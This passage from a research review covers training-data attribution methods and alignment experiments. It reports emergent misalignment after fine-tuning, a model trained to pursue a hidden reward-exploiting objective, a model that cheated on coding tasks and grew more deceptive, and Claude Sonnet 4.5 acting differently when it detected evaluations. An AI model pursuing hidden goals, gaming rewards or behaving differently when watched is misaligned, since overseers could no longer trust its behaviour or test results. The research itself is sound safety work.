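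Suppose a model starts at 0, sees the numbers 1, 2 and 6 once each, and moves halfway towards each number as it sees it. In the order 1, 2, 6 it ends at 3.625. Without the 6 it would have ended at 1.25, so the 6 added 2.375. In the order 6, 2, 1 it ends at 1.75. Without the 6 it would have ended at 1, so the 6 added only 0.75. The average over all six possible orders is 1.5. All of these figures are correct, but anyone who quotes one has to say whether it describes a single run or the average over all orders. Biderman and colleagues note that later data also has a larger influence in real training.

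Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, answered the question about averages by brute force. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled training images. For each image they wanted to explain, they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted the formula

predicted margin = constant + sum of θᵢ over the training images in the half

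where θᵢ is the contribution of training image i. They compared these predictions with the average of 100 networks trained on a new random half, and the correlation was above 0.99. This is surprisingly good for a formula that only adds, since training itself is anything but additive.

In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues also removed training images chosen for their likely importance. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. For about a fifth of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images made networks misclassify the test image on average.

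By their figures, training the 300,000 networks would take about a week on one machine with eight powerful processors, at 17 seconds per network. Language models take so much longer to train that the method is impractical for them. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful of trained networks. It treated each network's output as if it were a linear function of the weights, randomly compressed the gradients to a manageable size, and applied a standard influence formula. It then averaged over several networks to reduce the effect of random seeds. TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels, with on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

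Methods of this kind cannot explain why two networks trained on the same data differ, as some of the networks that formed questions did. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so that only the choice of examples can change the result.

Their method calculates the influence function exactly, by following the effect of each example through all of training. It starts with the finished weights and works backwards one training step at a time, adding up how much each example affected the output through that step. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the data and retrained, the predicted and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned to follow instructions.

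Ilyas and Engstrom ran the same tests on TRAK and on EK-FAC influence functions. The two methods' predictions correlated at only about 0.25 with the results for the CIFAR-10 network, and were no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. Some of that gap probably arises because TRAK averages over networks, while the tests concerned one run. But researchers studying language models have mostly had these two older methods to work with. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training data.

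Ilyas and Engstrom's exact calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output explained. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this by handling many outputs together. The original method's predictions get worse as more data is removed, for the same reason that it overestimated the mean of 1 and 2. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which ordinary training often doesn't do. One remedy is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but then it can't trace an output to anything the model saw before that.

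### Finding the same words

OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. Barez and colleagues explain that it relies on an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the entries would be "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Entries that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the tool can find them by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps.

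The tool then keeps the longest matches. In one example, a model wrote a short biography of Celine Dion, and OLMoTrace found several stretches of it in the training data, including one about her winning the Eurovision Song Contest.

A match shows that the words were in the training data. It doesn't show that the model would have written something different without them. If a fact appears on many web pages, removing the matching page would probably change nothing. So Barez and colleagues call OLMoTrace more a retrieval tool than an attribution method. A document can also influence an output without sharing a phrase with it. In one example they describe, a model translates a story about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese, and the influential training examples include a passage about a pop star's career, printed with its Chinese translation.

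### What a model needs to calculate a slope

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models of this size, using four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models drew on training text with a more abstract connection to the output, while the smaller ones depended more on text that resembled it. They checked their estimates against answers to the modified question about nearby weights, not against retraining. They studied only pretraining, and their models were smaller than the AI assistant whose answers they were trying to explain.

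Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether models look up the answers to reasoning questions or work them out. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining the model, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

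Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of the more obscure ones put to the larger model. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample turned up documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but had not ranked highly.

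Text that explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, ranked highly for the slope questions. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For factual questions, the documents that helped mostly differed from one question to the next.

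Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure, at least for these tasks. They concede that the models may instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, but they consider this unlikely because the sampled documents are clearly relevant and the tasks are elementary. That seems reasonable for subtracting and multiplying small numbers, but the argument would be weaker for a question that few people have written about.

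They also tested the technique by retraining, though only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 and trained again, with five runs for each method of choosing which to remove. Accuracy was 57 per cent when they removed examples at random and 38 per cent when they removed those with the highest influence scores. It was 43 per cent with a method that needs less computation and only compares the gradients of the training example and the question. So the scores do identify examples that matter, but the study did not repeat this check for the pretraining of a model this size, because it would cost far too much.

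Model size remains a constraint. Grosse and colleagues had worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters by 2023, but two years later Ilyas and Engstrom tested their exact method on a model of about 2 billion, and only in fine-tuning. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library for attribution on large language models, but Barez and colleagues still list the memory and computation needed for frontier models among the unsolved problems.

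### Which documents, and what the model took from them

A web page with code for calculating slopes contains a formula, a programming style, variable names and an example of working in steps. A high influence score applies to the whole page, so it doesn't show which of these mattered. Ruis and colleagues infer that the influence came from the formula, because the same pages helped with many slope questions, and because questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern. But they also found that the formatting of the steps seemed to account for some of the pattern.

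*Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions on pretraining data, found that influential examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property that researchers are trying to trace. They may instead share with the question another feature that tends to occur alongside that property. This mistake is easy to miss because someone reading a list of influential documents can usually think of a reason why they are there. Results also depend on the method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about what influenced a model.

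Sometimes the list is enough of an explanation. If a contractor had planted documents to make a model reveal passwords, anyone who found them would know what the model had learned. A developer who only wants to get rid of the behaviour may not even need to know that, if removing the documents works. Attribution also helps with Lindsay's complaint that the data set is too large to be part of an explanation, since 500 documents are far easier to read than 5 million.

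The list explains much less when many documents each contribute a little, as they did for the mathematical questions, or when the same documents could have taught the model different methods. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital, and pages that place Dallas in Texas without mentioning Austin turned out to have influenced that answer. This would suggest that the model had learned to use Texas as an intermediate step, but it wouldn't show whether the model did so in a given answer. Testing this would require an experiment inside the model, such as the California swap.

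Kowal and colleagues have begun to connect the two kinds of evidence with a method called Concept Influence, which Barez and colleagues describe. It traces a concept represented inside the model, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, back to the training examples that shaped it. A researcher can then see both the examples and something the model learned from them. The result still depends on which features the autoencoder found.

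## Alignment experiments that use training data and model internals

Researchers have studied an alignment failure called emergent misalignment through both the training data and the models' internals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

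Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to similar requests stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code therefore led to bad behavior only when the assistant gave it, without warning, to users who had not asked for it.

Someone could read all 6,000 training examples without predicting that the model would become broadly misaligned, because the examples contain bad code and nothing about crime or ruling the world. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) attributes this difficulty to the words people use. They describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and the result as something like "being generally evil", and the first description doesn't suggest the second.

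### Bad advice about cars

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first checked whether training data other than code could cause misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, for example, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

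Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the scores can't have described a malicious character in detail. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

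Training data consisting of bad car advice underspecifies what a model learns. The model can fit the data by learning to be wrong about cars, or by becoming a character who gives bad advice about everything. Researchers can distinguish the two only by asking the model about other subjects.

### A character from the pretraining data

To find out what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over some of its pretraining text. It gave them 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. Then they steered the model with each one:

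h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. A positive α adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and removing it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

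Their explanation is that pretraining on human writing teaches a model many characters, some of them nasty. A nasty character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on that advice can reduce the error by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits. This account uses both levels. The feature explains why bad advice about cars and a plan to rob a bank appear together, and pretraining explains why the model had such a feature.

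Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders with different seeds learn different features is a reason for caution about this particular list of ten. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in other companies' models with other autoencoders. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, one feature responded to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. Adding this feature to a well-behaved version of the model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the harmful fine-tuning produced.

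Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. These almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so steering with just any feature doesn't cause the effect. But only a fifth of the features they had chosen for their meaning produced such answers, and how much a feature had changed didn't predict whether it would.

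A feature that can cause misalignment is not always the one that caused it in a given model. In two of the four models, removing the feature that had been best at producing misalignment did not correct the fine-tuned versions across all three fields. Other features worked better: adding one for the assistant's description of its own role reduced misalignment from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

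### Detecting the change early, and undoing it

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions to find how much bad data it takes to produce misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, but only at 75 per cent for code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment on the behavioural test. Across the models they examined, the increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned.

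The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive than before on other tests. This is better evidence for an early warning system than the mixtures are, because the researchers had found the feature by studying a problem other than cheating.

Reversing the misalignment required no knowledge of the internals. Retraining the model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to almost zero. Retraining it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, but left it more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. The health advice seems to have suppressed the misaligned character more than it undid the original training on insecure code. The researchers say misaligned behaviour in general shouldn't be expected to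 be as easy to reverse as emergent misalignment.

They also call their case fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was so short and narrow that its effects were likely to be among the largest changes in the model. When they ignored the test questions and looked only at activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features still ranked among the top 100, but someone would have had to notice them in the list and work out that they mattered.

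After harmful fine-tuning, some questions bring out much more misalignment than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how it would score on that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity on training and test questions in partly the same directions. So the outcome depends on which model receives the data as well as on what the data contain.

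### Villains on the web

If the character came from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the documents it came from. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the pretraining data for their four models, so they used a million web pages from an open collection instead. They ranked the pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

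This is weaker attribution than an influence function provides, because a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on the pages. Training on the top 1,000 pages for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. The models' behaviour did not follow the same pattern, as the results for Gemma 3 show.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
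|---|---|---|
| 5,400 pieces of subtly harmful medical advice | 35% | 5% |
| 1,000 of the matching web pages, tidied up and turned into replies | 5% | 32% |
| 1,000 new question-and-answer pairs that a language model based on such pages | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 new pairs based on random pages | 4% | About the same as the row above |

Fine-tuning on the human writing mostly made the model incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model rewrote from the same material made it misaligned, more than rewritten random pages did. Both the subject matter and something about the form therefore affect the result. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style is responsible, since the rewritten pairs had both. In one interpretation they offer, fine-tuning ties a character the model already has to the role of assistant. The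 machine-written pairs would then evoke that character without needing to teach the model anything new.

A safety team that searched a fine-tuning set for pages about villains would therefore be looking for the wrong thing, even though such pages activate the right feature. The researchers did at least learn from the features what to test. A real test of where the character came from would involve adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to do.

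### Persona vectors

Anthropic researchers developed a related tool in 2025 that needs no sparse autoencoder. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from a description of a character trait in ordinary language. The model produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

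v = average of h with the trait − average of h without it

A researcher can track the model's activity along v during a conversation to see whether the trait is growing, or subtract some of v from that activity to suppress the trait.

The vector can also be used to check data before training. For each training example, the researchers measured how far the written answer pointed along v and compared this with the same measurement for the model's own answer to the question. If the answers in the data point further towards flattery than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model flatter more. The comparison predicted how traits changed after fine-tuning, and it identified some problematic examples that a language model checking the text had missed.

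Emergent misalignment shows why checking training data against a model's internal representations might work better than reading the data. The aim is to predict how an example will change the particular model being trained, and that model's representations are a reasonable place to look. However, the method finds only traits that somebody thought to describe, and nobody would have made a vector for "evil" to check a set of Python exercises unless they already suspected a problem.

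### An audit with a hidden objective

In the studies described so far, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model, but in 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a blind test. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are networks that score answers during training in place of a person. The model first learned from documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of those biases, and it then exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

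Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective.

Every team had either both the weights and the data or neither, so the comparison between teams can't separate the contribution of interpretability from that of the data. The data also contained documents that described the biases in plain words, which a team could find by searching once it had a rough idea of what to look for. The result does show that access to the model and its data can reveal an objective that auditors miss in conversation, which is relevant to deciding what outside auditors should be allowed to see.

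### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training text that shows no sign of it. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers alone developed the same preference. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

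The effect didn't appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A toy example shows why the starting point might matter. Suppose a network has one weight, w, its number output is w, and its preference for cats is 3w. The teacher and the student both start with w at 1. Training the teacher to prefer cats more strongly raises its w to 1.2, which also changes its number output. A student that learns to copy that output also ends up with w at 1.2, so its preference for cats rises from 3 to 3.6. If the student's number output and preference depended on separate weights, copying the teacher's output would not change its preference. Large models have billions of weights, but two that start with the same weights share many accidental connections of this sort.

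The student wouldn't prefer cats without the training data, so in that sense the data explain the preference. But the explanation also has to include the student's starting weights and where the numbers came from, because a person who read only the data would learn nothing about cats.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on numbers, and easily found evidence of that preference in its activations. They ran this model and the original on ordinary web pages unrelated to cats and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the first few tokens. When they translated that difference into words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten.

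### Why that was so easy

Minder and colleagues see this success as a warning. They applied the method to 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts about baking, some were emergently misaligned, and others were hiding a secret word. The researchers gave the activation differences to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask each model five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning, or recognised that something was wrong with the advice, for 91 per cent of the models. With the activation differences but no questions, it still succeeded for 82 per cent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but could not see the activations succeeded for 39 per cent.

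The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the activity along that direction with the original model's. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

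The trace faded when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made one model learn the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

This affects how much weight to give most of the experiments above. Researchers fine-tune models narrowly because they need to know what the model has learned, but narrow fine-tuning also makes this unusually easy to read from the model's internals. For one model in the collection that showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, the activation differences yielded words like "stocks" and "investments". A developer looking for an unwanted habit in a commercial model trained on millions of varied conversations should expect a much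 fainter signal.

The warning applies less to the steering results. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, which had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning, made it misaligned. So the direction already existed in that model, although Wang and colleagues found it through the narrow fine-tuning.

### Taking documents out

Developers can also try to prevent a problem by changing the pretraining data, which they can do without knowing anything about the model's internals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to keep models from learning information related to biological weapons. They were concerned about models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune away its safety training, often in a few hundred steps.

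Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on risky biology, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put back those that looked harmless. They then trained separate models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered text.

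The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about risky biology and about as well on everything else. They remained worse on the biology questions even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of papers covering the missing material. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, withstood. One of those safeguards also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

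The difference fits what interpretability researchers have found about fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts abilities that a model already has. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place for somebody to recover, while filtering the papers out of the training data keeps the model from learning it. But when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects stopped this, and worked well alongside filtering. No defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

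Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. A model needs no special facts to be rude, and it may need to have seen rudeness to avoid it. They present this explanation as a guess that fits the results they had.

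### Putting documents in

Misalignment is a propensity, so on this view adding text should affect it more than removing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Alignment Pretraining*, to find out whether models behave badly partly because their training data includes so much science fiction and safety research about AI systems that behave badly. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training data about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents about AI systems in dangerous situations. The AI systems made bad choices in one model's documents and good choices in the other's.

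Each test question gave the model a situation and two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. The researchers had written extra documents for the situations in the first set of questions but not for those in the second.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
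| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent is the most convincing result, because none of the added documents covered those situations.

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker than it looks. With two options per question, a model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are close to chance. The filtered model's 31 and 22 per cent do suggest that the web text had some effect. Each condition also had only one training run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so it is unknown how much the numbers would change with another seed.

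The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 34 per cent. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also ended up making fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think, but haven't tested, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, the same idea O'Brien and colleagues had about rudeness.

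Good examples in pretraining did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This isn't very surprising if that kind of misalignment comes from a character the model learned from human writing, since the data still included villains.

Both groups showed that training data caused a change in behaviour, but not what changed inside the model. A model could score 6 per cent because it has a settled disposition to behave well, or because it has learned which of two answers an AI in a story is supposed to give. The score would be the same in either case, but the model's behaviour in a long task with real tools would be quite different. Tice and colleagues have released their models so that others can compare their internals.

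### Reading preference data through the model

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used internal features to audit training data in advance, then checked the audit by training the model. They used Dolci, a public collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. But preferred answers may also be longer or more flattering, and the model can learn those traits instead.

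They ran a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair and grouped features that tend to be active together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features were active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and whether the gap was unusually large for some subjects. Each large gap is a prediction about what the model will learn. They then compared the model's answers from before and after training. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed.

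A second version of the audit started with each type of prompt and predicted what the data would teach the model to do with it. Its predictions accounted for only 58 per cent. Many of the prompt types each made up about a thousandth of the data, so their effects were small and hard to measure. But this version found some odd behaviours that the data would teach, such as going along with users' own theories of physics and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects.

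More seriously, the first version revealed that in a number of pairs the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, so the data rewarded the model for complying. The model was indeed less safe after training. In one example, it went from refusing a request to answering it with a few disclaimers. Dolci is widely used, and anyone could have read those pairs, but it contains a great many and nobody knew which ones to read.

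Having found an unwanted lesson, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about this kind of training. If π₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer and r is the answer's reward, the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π₀ × e^(r/β)

where β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose the original model uses bold headings in 10 per cent of its answers, and the data give headings an accidental bonus of 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of a heading are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and headings appear in 45 per cent of answers. A developer with a feature that detects headings can subtract its score from the reward, which cancels the bonus and leaves the rate at 10 per cent.

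That is one of four remedies they compare. A developer can also delete the examples or words that teach the trait, or steer the model towards the trait during training so that fitting the data doesn't require learning it. The fourth remedy is to ask for the trait in the training prompts and leave the request out afterwards. This resembles the control with the computer security class, where the prompt gave a good reason for the insecure code and so prevented training on that code from changing the model's character.

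To test the remedies, they planted traits in the data, including a habit of bringing up goblins. After they rewrote 5 per cent of the examples, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard set of tests. All four remedies could reduce planted traits, but deleting words did little against broad traits such as overconfidence, which aren't tied to particular words. For formatting habits that came from Dolci itself, deleting words and adjusting the reward worked best, though the results depended a good deal on how well the detector identified the habit.

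## Where alignment researchers think the effort should go

Researchers can agree on what these experiments found and still disagree about what to work on next. Some want better ways to interpret trained models, while others want to understand training well enough to prevent problems. Steven Byrnes looks to the brain's reward system, and Johannes Mayer wants to design an intelligent system whose workings people understand from the start. Another common view is that developers need none of this if they test their models and add safeguards.

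Interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves. Barez and colleagues sort interpretability work into six orientations and rate each one by judgement rather than measurement.

| Orientation | Aim | Expected to help | Robustness to a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve tasks that stand in for future safety problems | Soon | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model works | In the long term | High |
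| Developmental | Explain mathematically how structures form in training | In the long term | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control what training produces | In the medium term | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | In the medium term | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems do the analysis | Soon | Low |

A team can combine several of these orientations. The two that study training are both rated "unknown" for deception, presumably because hardly anyone has tried to detect a deceptive model by studying its training. The low ratings are easier to explain, since a deceptive model may give false reports about itself, and an AI system that labels millions of features can repeat one mistake across all of them.

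### Reading the model before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers need to be able to interpret models before AI becomes very powerful. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports in its article *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that he compared AI to a bus that people can't slow down but can try to steer. He also discussed using interpretability as a test set, a check on the finished model that developers keep out of its training.

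The best reason for such a check is that models can recognise tests. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made its safety results hard to interpret. More test questions might not have helped, because the model could have recognised those too. Barez and colleagues explain that the researchers instead found a direction in the activations that suppressed this awareness, then observed how the model behaved without it.

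This experiment didn't explain how the model recognises a test, and supporters of pragmatic interpretability, such as Nanda and his colleagues, don't think it had to. They choose proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can study today that resemble ones they expect in more powerful systems. The blind audit of a model with a hidden objective was one such task. They judge a method by its results on these tasks, and they are happy to use one that ignores the model's internals if it works better, as simple prompting often does.

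Supporters of ambitious interpretability, such as Gao, think partial understanding can't guarantee that future systems are safe, because finding one hidden goal doesn't rule out another. Gao wants researchers to measure progress towards complete understanding, starting with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve. One measure is whether a feature's description predicts when the feature is active. Another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

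Gao acknowledges that current tools fall far short of this. Circuit tracing gave its developers satisfying insight into only a minority of the prompts they tried, which is far too few to rule anything out. Only the pragmatic programme can help with a model that a company wants to release this year, though the ambitious one may help with later models. Some researchers hope to make that more likely by training models to have simpler circuits.

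Biderman and colleagues object that companies' needs and worries about advanced AI have pushed interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. Such an explanation may satisfy a customer or a regulator, but it doesn't tell a developer how to avoid the same problem in the next model.

### Learning to write as well as read

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment methods, from fine-tuning on good answers to training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers do this without knowing how the data will affect the model's internal structure. The researchers therefore want a science of interpretability, for "learning to read" that structure, and a science of patterning, for "learning to write" it by choosing the data.

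Some alignment researchers argue that a developer could specify the right behaviour perfectly and still train a model that behaves differently. Suppose a company writes thousands of pages of rules, and only one way of behaving satisfies all of them. A simple rule of thumb might agree with the rules in nearly every training example and be much easier to learn. Singular learning theory implies that an idealised learner can favour the rule of thumb until it has enough data.

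In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet turned the idea into a method. It starts from the relation

dμ = χ dh

Here h lists how much of each kind of example the training data contain, and μ lists measurements of structures inside the network. The table χ gives the susceptibilities, or how much each measurement changes when one kind of example becomes slightly more common. Someone who has the table can also use it backwards:

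dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of the table, which gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in structure.

Suppose adding a unit of poetry raises structure A by 2 and structure B by 1, while adding a unit of computer code raises each by 1. A developer could then raise A by 1 without changing B by adding one unit of poetry and removing one unit of code. If poetry also raised both structures equally, no combination of changes to the two could change A without changing B.

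Wang and Murfet tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to its induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also used the bracket task of Li and colleagues, which a network can solve by counting brackets or by checking nesting. Their calculation identified strings whose brackets almost nest correctly or that have almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adjusting the data accordingly changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

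This is an advance on guessing what data to add, but both experiments had a known target. Wang and Murfet knew the two bracket rules before they started. A company can't use this method to make an unintended goal harder to learn if nobody has thought of that goal. The method also assumes that gradient descent favours roughly the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, an assumption Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis.

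### Arithmetic without the pirate

Goodfire wants to intervene during training, using what interpretability tools reveal about each example. It calls this intentional design. In its illustration, a model trains on text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and it learns to do both. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire's researchers calculated for each sparse autoencoder feature

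contribution = a × (d · g)

where a is the feature's activity, d is its direction and g is the gradient at that layer. They averaged this over the tokens. The features with large contributions included some for pirate speech, along with others for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because talking like a pirate still reduces the error and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms can work. It admits that a developer could solve this particular problem by rewriting the examples in ordinary English. More broadly, it hopes a language model with a written constitution could monitor what each example is about to teach and decide what to keep.

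That only works if the labels stay accurate. A feature that represents pirate speech at the start of training may represent something else later, and Goodfire lists this drift among the hardest problems it has to solve.

### Training against a detector

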